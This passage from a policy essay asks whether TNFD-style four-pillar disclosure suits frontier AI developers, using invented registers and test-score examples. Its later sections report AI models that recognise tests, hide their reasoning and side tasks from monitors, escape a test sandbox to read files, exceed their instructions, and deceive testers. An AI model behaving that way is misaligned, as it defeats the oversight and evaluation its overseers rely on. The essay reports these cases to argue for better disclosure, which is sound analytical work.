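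Congress could override both states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a light national standard. The order cannot itself repeal a state law. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on another, which would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither had become law by early December 2026.

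The Hiroshima framework, which the G7 started and the OECD runs, is the closest of the four to TNFD. It is voluntary, annual and open to companies of any size. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Companies attest to the accuracy of their own answers (OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*), and nobody checks them. Saeri and colleagues note that reviewers of the first round found the answers high-level and hard to compare or verify. Close readers of TNFD reports found much the same.

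The OECD released a second version in May 2026, with structured questions and separate ones for model developers, and more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it (OECD (2026)). Saeri and colleagues point out that the new version still has no questions about which AI risks a company is exposed to, or which safeguard addresses which risk. A developer could describe its entire risk process without naming a risk, just as the invented chocolate maker could describe its estimates without naming a farm.

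### How outsiders grade developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies that build large AI models on how much they publish about their training data, computing power, usage and monitoring. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. The two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers added new indicators and companies in 2025, but some companies did become much less open. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

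The kind of customer may matter as well. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored around five times as high as the other nine on the items about how they build their models. Business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract, an opportunity that people who could be harmed by somebody else's use of a model don't have.

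The second grading is closer to severe risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asks independent experts to grade nine companies in six areas. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores from the July edition, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0:

| Company | Score or grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) |
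| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | F |

The grades cover what companies do as well as what they publish, and the institute campaigns on the subject, so a C is an opinion about conduct rather than a measure of reporting quality. The reviewers' factual findings are more useful here. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index aims to put reputational pressure on companies, but that pressure was not enough to keep these commitments in place. Outsiders could still see the change because the companies had published their earlier commitments.

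### The conditions compared

The TNFD reused the four-pillar template under conditions that were often similar to those of climate reporting. Frontier AI differs from nature in six ways that could make the template easier or harder to reuse.

| Condition | Nature | Frontier AI | Effect on the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters | More than 1,000 | About a dozen | Easier to check |
| Main readers | Investors | Regulators and the public | Harder |
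| Ownership | Many listed companies | A mixture, with more now listing | Becoming easier |
| Timing | Once a year | With each new model | Harder |
| Measurement | Many units, each well defined | Contested tests | Harder |
| Secrecy | Locations of sites and suppliers | Details that could help an attacker | Harder in public reports, easier through regulators |

#### A dozen reporters

The two gradings cover nine and 13 companies, and some of the 13, such as Midjourney, are not frontier developers. Koike graded 65 Japanese nature reports, so a regulator with a modest staff could read every frontier model report in full. It could also question the developers afterwards, which no investor could do for every company in a portfolio. Frontier AI reporting therefore has much less need for short, standard answers that readers can compare across thousands of companies.

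The disadvantage of a small group is that one missing company leaves a large gap. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories. If they offer advanced models in the EU, they must still comply with the AI Act, but they can do so in their own way, which will make their reports harder to compare with the others. TNFD could grow by recruiting keen volunteers and letting the rest follow, but in frontier AI the developer that declines to volunteer may be the one whose disclosures regulators most need.

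#### Readers who are not investors

TCFD expected investors to act on disclosures because climate change could cost them money. This incentive is weak for the worst AI harms, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. If the disaster happens, the shares become worthless, so the shareholders' expected loss is $1 billion a year, or 0.1% of the company's value. The other $9 billion falls on other people. An investor could read an honest account of this risk and have almost no reason to pay less for the shares.

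A pension fund that owns shares across the whole stock market has a stronger reason to care, because the same disaster would hurt its other holdings. But selling one developer's shares would do little to protect the fund, so it would have to use its shareholder votes or press governments for rules.

Evidence from large companies fits this argument, because the risks they leave out are the ones we would expect if they applied a financial filter. Saeri and colleagues checked public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the 15 that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, which can lead to lawsuits, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Almost none of the 200 companies mentioned the race to deploy AI at the expense of safety, which the experts ranked among the most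 severe risks. The group of developers is small, however, and a company may manage a risk without writing about it.

The AI laws don't apply this filter. California's threshold counts deaths and damage to anyone, whether or not they affect the developer's profits, and the EU report goes to an office whose job is to protect the public. Regulators who reused the four pillars would therefore have to drop TCFD's test of what matters, which TNFD kept as its baseline.

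#### Listed and private developers

Saeri and colleagues had to leave OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek out of the sample they drew in December 2025 because none of them was listed on a stock exchange. TCFD wanted its disclosures to appear in the annual reports that listed companies file, so for a while the main frontier developers had no natural place to put them.

More frontier AI developers are going public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), and OpenAI's listing is expected next year (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Google, Meta and Alibaba were already listed, either directly or through a parent company. Four-pillar reporting in annual filings could soon cover most of the leading Western developers.

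Anthropic's prospectus gives an early idea of what investors would get from reporting on frontier AI risk. It warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when Meta went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Despite this length, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear costs for safety, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who covers AI safety.

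The warning did not deter investors. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion and that its shares rose on the first day. Investors may have thought the risk remote, or they may have known about it for years and already taken it into account. The warning satisfied the duty to disclose but gave buyers no figure to use.

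#### Reports tied to releases

TNFD reports follow the financial year because a factory's water use changes slowly, but AI models change faster. Saeri and colleagues cite research which found that the length of task an AI agent can complete by itself has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows about 3.3-fold in a year. If a developer's agent could complete a two-hour task at the time of one annual report, its newer agent could complete a task of more than six hours by the next. Task length is only one measure of ability, but a risk assessment based on the older model could be badly out of date.

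Annual reporting still suits things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. It works poorly for test results, which would fall under metrics in TCFD's template and appear once a year. California and the EU have dealt with this by requiring a report before each new model is released.

A company can also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A report published at release misses this internal use, which is why California's separate assessments of it matter. Nature reporting offers little guidance on this, because a factory affects its river only once it is running, when the annual report already covers it.

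#### Tests without an agreed unit

TNFD had too many metrics, but most used settled units. Two engineers reading the meter at the drinks maker's dry plant would get the same number of cubic metres. Tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities are less settled. A model might correctly answer 20 of a developer's 100 questions about making a pathogen, then 60 when given better instructions and a search tool. Neither score measures how much the model would help a real attacker, who also needs materials, a laboratory and time.

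A low score is therefore hard to interpret, since the model may be weak or the testers may not have tried hard enough. The drinks maker cannot lower its meter reading by putting less effort into reading the meter. A developer could honestly report a reassuring figure by running a modest test and describing it accurately.

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), from a non-profit whose members include companies and campaigners, acknowledges that AI metrics are at an early stage of development and that many AI risks are hard to express as numbers. Meta's results also illustrate the problem, because it scored below average in the transparency index but came fourth of nine in the AI Safety Index. The two indices measure different things, and there is no shared measure of severe risk that could reconcile them.

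This condition is the clearest reason that frontier AI is a harder case than nature. It affects the part of the template that gave TNFD the most trouble, and TNFD could at least measure land, water and pollution.

#### Details that could help an attacker

Companies reporting on nature can usually protect a sensitive site by naming only its district. A report on an AI model can also reveal sensitive details, such as which questions get past a safeguard or which step in making a weapon the model explained well. These can be withheld too, for example by reporting that a model crossed the developer's threshold for biological risk without publishing the test questions, but outsiders then cannot judge whether the test was any good.

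The laws deal with secrecy by giving regulators more than they give the public. The AI Office receives the full report and the public receives a summary, and California exempts incident reports and the assessments of internal use from its public records law. TNFD has no regulator behind it, so a company that withholds a location withholds it from everybody. Saeri and colleagues find a precedent in cybersecurity, where listed companies in the US publicly describe how they manage the risk, while critical-infrastructure companies report incidents and weaknesses to regulators in confidence. They argue that confidential reports should supplement the public record, not replace it, because only a public record lets researchers compare companies over time. Secrecy is therefore a smaller obstacle for AI than it looks, provided that the regulator has staff who can understand the reports.

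### Proposals to use the template, and objections

Several groups have proposed something close to the four pillars for AI. *AI-Related Risk* (Witzel and Bhargava, 2023) made an early case for overseeing AI through the kind of environmental, social and governance reporting that investors already read. Diligent describes an investors' framework from the British pension manager Railpen that groups expectations of companies under governance, strategy, risk management and performance reporting.

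The most developed version is Partnership on AI's draft of July 2026. It has ten recommended disclosures:

- two on governance, covering the board and management
- three on strategy, covering risks and opportunities, impacts on people and the environment, and the views of those affected
- two on how the company finds and manages the issues
- three on metrics and targets

The draft repeats several of TNFD's decisions. It adds impacts to risks and opportunities, includes questions about affected people, and lets each company use the definition of materiality provided by its regulator or reporting standard. It was not designed for frontier developers. It suits a bank that uses AI to screen loans as well as it suits OpenAI, and none of its ten disclosures mentions dangerous capabilities or loss of control. It shows that the pillars can accommodate AI as a business topic, which is an easier test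 than accommodating frontier AI risk.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using American securities law instead. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a material cyberattack within four days and describe each year how they manage cyber risk. The proposal would add similar requirements for AI, with a new disclosure item for incidents and an annual account of governance. This would address part of the timing problem, though a company would presumably judge an incident by what it meant for investors.

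Saeri and colleagues take climate reporting as their model more directly. They describe AI disclosure today as voluntary, scattered and inconsistent, as climate disclosure was before TCFD. They propose that all large companies report on a small common set of AI risks, with further risks depending on the company's industry and its role in developing or using AI. They also cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once the UK made emissions reporting compulsory. This is good evidence that disclosure can change conduct, and nature reporting has not yet produced any like it. But those companies had a number to reduce, and a developer told to disclose the chance that its model helps a terrorist has nothing comparable.

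Published objections to TCFD's structure are harder to find. None of these writers argues that the four headings are wrong for AI. Their objections concern the financial purpose behind the headings, and much of the material comes from people who favour disclosure. Saeri and colleagues warn that companies left to choose will report the risks to their own finances and neglect those that fall on the public. A table in Partnership on AI's draft rates securities filings as a primary source for investors and of limited use to safety researchers. It rates model reports as a primary source for regulators, business customers, insurers and researchers, and a secondary one for investors.

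Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* accordingly treats investor reporting as one tool among several, alongside system cards, incident reports and reports to regulators, and argues that companies need guidance on applying existing standards to AI rather than a new standard. That argument is reasonable for the bank with its loan software, whose AI risks mostly affect its own accounts through fines, complaints and bad loans. It is less convincing for a frontier developer, because existing investor standards would let the developer leave out a severe risk to the public that it did not expect to affect its own prospects.

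## What an adapted template for AI developers would need

A regulator who wanted four-pillar reports from frontier developers could start with the 14 disclosures that TNFD recommends, which already cover harm and location. The example here applies them to a fictional frontier developer, and all the figures are invented.

The developer has three models. Its main model answers questions, writes software and finds security flaws, and 30 million people use it through a public service. It also released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a smaller model, so anyone can download and run a copy. Its next model is unreleased, but 400 of the developer's researchers already use it every day.

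### The 14 disclosures in order

In the table, "carry over" means the item works once "nature" is changed to "severe AI risk". "Reword" means the subject fits but developers would have to disclose something more exact. "Replace" means the subject does not fit. The adapted template omits dependencies throughout because, although developers depend on chips and electricity, a shortage of either would not endanger the public.

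| TNFD item | Decision | What the developer would report | Reason from nature reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance A: board oversight | Reword | Which risk decisions reached the board, and what it decided | In EY's scores, companies gave about a third of the governance detail TNFD wanted |
| Governance B: management's role | Reword | Who can stop a training run or a release, and whether they did so this year | The same thin detail, on facts that need no ecological data |
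| Governance C: engagement | Reword | Which outside experts and public bodies it consulted, and what it changed | 46 of 65 Japanese reports earned one star out of four |
| Strategy A: issues found | Reword | Severe harms its models could cause to anyone | The financial test lets a company leave out a neighbour's loss |
| Strategy B: effects on the business | Carry over | What the risks, and delays for safety, could cost it | Investors still need this |
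| Strategy C: scenarios | Replace | An argument that each use is safe enough, and what would overturn it | Companies often used scenarios to restate existing goals |
| Strategy D: priority locations | Replace | A register of where each model is in use, and with what access | The drinks maker's total hid its dry plant |
| Risk and impact management A(i): own operations | Reword | How it tests models, which version it tested and how hard the testers tried | Companies chose their own maps and distances, so readers could not compare results |
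| Risk and impact management A(ii): value chain | Reword | Who builds on its models, and what it knows about them | Companies used averages where they could not trace suppliers |
| Risk and impact management B: managing issues | Reword | Which safeguard addresses which risk, and the evidence that it works | A general paragraph could earn credit in the counts |
| Risk and impact management C: general risk process | Carry over | How this work feeds its general risk process | TNFD had already moved this item from climate almost intact |
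| Metrics and targets A: risk and opportunity | Carry over | Revenue that depends on each model | Sums of money share a unit |
| Metrics and targets B: dependencies and impacts | Replace | Test results and incidents for each entry in the register | Without a common unit, TNFD kept figures for different places separate |
| Metrics and targets C: targets | Replace | Thresholds, and the action each one triggers | Targets were the least covered item in TNFD's AI scan |

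Three items carry over, seven need rewording and four need replacing. All four items that need replacing were among the five that companies covered least in TNFD's 2025 scan.

The governance items need rewording because they are too easy to answer. A developer could satisfy TNFD's wording with "The board's risk committee regularly reviews AI safety." The adapted items would need to require details that a regulator could check against the minutes, such as "The committee met on 3 March, considered the next model's test results and delayed staff use by three weeks."

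Targets do not fit AI developers. A drinks maker can aim to draw less water, but a developer sells capability and will not aim for a less capable model. It can instead promise to take a particular action once a model reaches a particular capability level.

### Locate: a register of uses

LEAP's first phase would produce a register instead of a map. The invented developer's register has five entries:

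| Use | Model | Who has access | What the model can reach | Main safeguard | Can the developer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | Next | 400 staff | Company code and servers | Software that monitors every session | Yes |
| Public service | Main | 30 million people | Web search | A filter that blocks dangerous requests | Yes |
| Vetted security firms | Main | 2,000 people at 200 firms | Tools for testing software | Identity checks, but no filter on hacking requests | Yes |
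| Connected tools | Main | 5,000 business customers | Customers' email, files and payments | The filter, plus limits that each customer chooses | Yes, at some cost to customers |
| Downloadable weights | Small | Anyone | Whatever the user connects | Training to refuse, which users can undo | No |

A developer can complete all but the last entry more easily than the drinks maker could trace its sugar, because the developer issues the accounts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) already groups the company's safeguards by research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

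An AI register would have so few entries that the developer would have no reason to screen any out. It could list every use, including those the developer considers safe, whereas TNFD's wording let a company omit a warehouse beside a marsh if it decided the site was not worth mentioning.

### Evaluate: one test score in two settings

In the Evaluate phase, the developer works out what each model can do and what harm could follow in each use. This requires testing the model both with safeguards lowered and as users meet it. OpenAI (2026) drew this distinction in August, explaining that some cybersecurity tests deliberately lower safeguards to measure underlying capability, and that its public versions do not ordinarily behave this way.

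Suppose a developer's main model completes 60 of 100 test attacks on computer systems with its filter off. The developer could publish that score as a company-wide figure. The table shows the same model over a year in two of its uses.

| | Public service | Vetted security firms |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 30 million | 2,000 |
| Test score with the filter off | 60% | 60% |
| Attackers | 300 (one user in 100,000) | 1 thief with a stolen account |
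| Attempts by each attacker | 10 | 1,000 before the developer notices |
| Total attempts | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that get past the filter | 5% | 100%, as there is no filter |
| Attempts that reach the model | 150 | 1,000 |
| Successful attacks, at 60% | 90 | 600 |

The vetted firms have fewer than one in 10,000 of the users but account for 600 of the 690 successful attacks, or 87%. Readers could not tell this from a score of 60%, or from the true statement that more than 99.9% of users have the filter.

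If the developer then admits 400 more firms, and thieves steal three accounts a year instead of one, successful attacks through the programme rise to 1,800 but the test score stays at 60%. The drinks maker's water total likewise stayed the same when it moved production to the dry plant.

The two uses also need different measures of safety. For the public service, the useful figure is the share of attacks the filter stops, and for the vetted firms it is how soon the developer notices a stolen account. If the developer closed the account after 100 attempts, successful attacks would fall from 600 to 60.

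These numbers are much less reliable than water meter readings. The developer can measure the score and the filter, but it has to guess how many attackers there are. A single attack on a hospital could also do more damage than the other 689 together.

Anthropic already offers one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable, the public version, blocks high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. Anthropic notes in each section of the system card which version it tested, which is the minimum a register would need. It kept this arrangement for their successors in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

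The looser setting also has benefits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that such models have helped defenders secure critical software. The developer's report should therefore describe what the vetted firms achieve, so that readers can understand why the developer keeps its riskiest use open.

### Assess and prepare: from severity to a decision

In the Assess phase, the developer would judge how bad each harm could be and whether the safeguards reduce it enough. It would apply the test of harm to others first, and use the financial test only to decide what also belongs in its annual filing.

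Severity has no standard unit, but developers have begun to define similar levels. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical danger if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic defines its CB-1 level in almost the same way. A regulator could turn such definitions into a common scale, although each company now uses its own tests to decide which level its model has reached.

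OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or instructions may reveal greater abilities. The hypothetical developer should treat its 60% success rate the same way. If an attacker with better tools succeeded 80% of the time, the stolen account would produce 800 successful attacks.

In the Prepare phase, the developer acts and reports. Suppose it decided in advance that once a model completes half the test attacks, nobody may use it unfiltered unless the developer can close a suspicious account within 100 attempts. The main model has passed that level and the monitoring is too slow, so managers stop admitting new firms and turn the filter on for existing ones. The public entry might read: "Main model, 200 vetted firms. Completed 60 of 100 test attacks. Filter restored on 4 May until account monitoring meets our rule." The regulator would also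 receive the test questions and account logs, and investors would learn about the lost revenue.

### Where the parallel breaks

Unlike a river basin, which stays in one place, software can be copied. Once people download the small model, the developer cannot count the copies, see how they are used or recall them. If a thief copied the next model's weights, the developer might not know about the new use. The register therefore lists only the access the developer has granted, which can be much shorter than a list of where its models run. It also goes out of date quickly, because a customer can connect the main model to a payment system in an afternoon.

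An AI model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, a problem that does not arise when measuring an ecosystem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cast four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Reassuring test results may therefore become less reliable as models improve.

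Attackers also adapt. If they found a method that cut the filter's success rate from 95% to 50%, the public service would have 900 successful attacks instead of 90, more than the vetted firms' 600, so the developer's ranking of its uses could reverse within a week.

Testing an AI model can also be dangerous itself, unlike measuring a river. OpenAI disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended limits of a test. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated low severity. The invented developer's register should therefore have a sixth entry, for tests.

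### Six additions

Rewording TNFD's items would still leave gaps, and a regulator would need to add six things.

| Addition | What the rule would require | What TNFD has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | Report any severe harm the models could cause, whoever bears it | A financial baseline, with impacts on others optional |
| Unreleased models | Describe models that staff use or that the developer has abandoned | Nothing comparable |
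| Thresholds tied to actions | Publish each level and its consequence before testing | Targets, with no set consequence for missing them |
| Incident reports | Report serious incidents within days, and list near misses | Fines, lawsuits and formal cases, but not unproven complaints |
| Event-driven timing | Update the register before staff use or release, and after an incident or a change in access | Reports that follow the financial year |
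| Outside checking | Let independent testers repeat the main tests and publish the results | No independent check |

California and the EU already require parts of this, including reports before release and reports of serious incidents.

#### Thresholds that changed a release

Developers already publish thresholds tied to actions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches its "High" level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards,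 so the threshold changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, records a similar "striking leap" in scores on many tests. The company responded by giving the model only to selected organisations.

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, which would have made both faults more dangerous.

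Outsiders would struggle to work out how much loss-of-control risk would lead OpenAI to withhold a model. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except for risks from AI that improves itself. Under an adapted template, companies would state their threshold in advance, for example as the share of tests in which a model may deceive its testers before the company withholds it.

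#### Unreleased models and timing

OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Rules that require reports only when a model is released would not have covered the cancellation, although a regulator may learn more from why a developer abandoned a model than from why it launched one. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. California's confidential assessments of internal use would give the state some of the missing information, but the public would not see them.

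On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) had already recommended doing risk work before the final training run, partly to reduce the burden later. The invented developer's next model should therefore have entered the register before the first of the 400 researchers used it.

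The template would also need to cover later changes to a model. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* states that OpenAI reconsiders the model reports for its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new connections increase the risk. This approach suits frontier AI much better than an annual report.

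Incidents can also change a developer's plans within weeks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited early evidence about Astra's abilities and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as signs of growing risk. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

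### Would the measures stay thin?

Nature reporting gives sceptics good reason to expect that AI developers would write fluently about governance but disclose little about measures. In EY's review, companies covered governance more often than any other pillar but gave little detail. A frontier developer also has lawyers and policy staff, and its own models can write a competent paragraph about a board committee in seconds.

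Existing model reports suggest a slightly different problem, which is that they contain many measures but some of them settle very little. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, most of them about tests. In one test, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful ran a simulated influence campaign and scored in the range linked to one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic judged the result inconclusive because the test seemed so easy that it couldn't separate strong models from weaker ones, and because its targets were simulated people. That may well be right, but a threshold is a much weaker constraint if the company selling the model also decides whether the test counts.

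Supporters of the template can reply that law and outside evaluation could supply what voluntary reporting lacked. The EU's AI Office already has powers over developers that TNFD never had over companies. Because there are only about a dozen developers, one outside team could also run the same test on every leading model, with the same tools and effort. Developers could not then get a low score by testing half-heartedly.

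Outside evaluation does not work like that yet. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its system card itself. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it good access, including a version without the usual safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published, as METR disclosed at the top of its findings. This approval gives readers reason to trust the evaluation less, just as a lender would trust a company's accounts less if its press office had to approve the auditor's opinion.

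In November OpenAI went further with a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work on site under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This is an improvement, but it is still an arrangement between a company and assessors it has agreed to admit. Financial auditors also work for the companies they check, but the law determines who may be an auditor and what the audit covers. In September OpenAI endorsed two California bills that would move AI in this direction, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

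The reply is strongest for facts that a developer already has, such as its register, its stopped releases, its incidents and the time it takes to close a stolen account. A regulator can demand these and compare them with the logs. The reply is weaker for the severity of harm, because a law cannot require a good test that does not yet exist, and outside testers also face models that may recognise a test. An inspector could confirm the hypothetical developer's score of 60%, but not its guess that thieves would steal one account a year.
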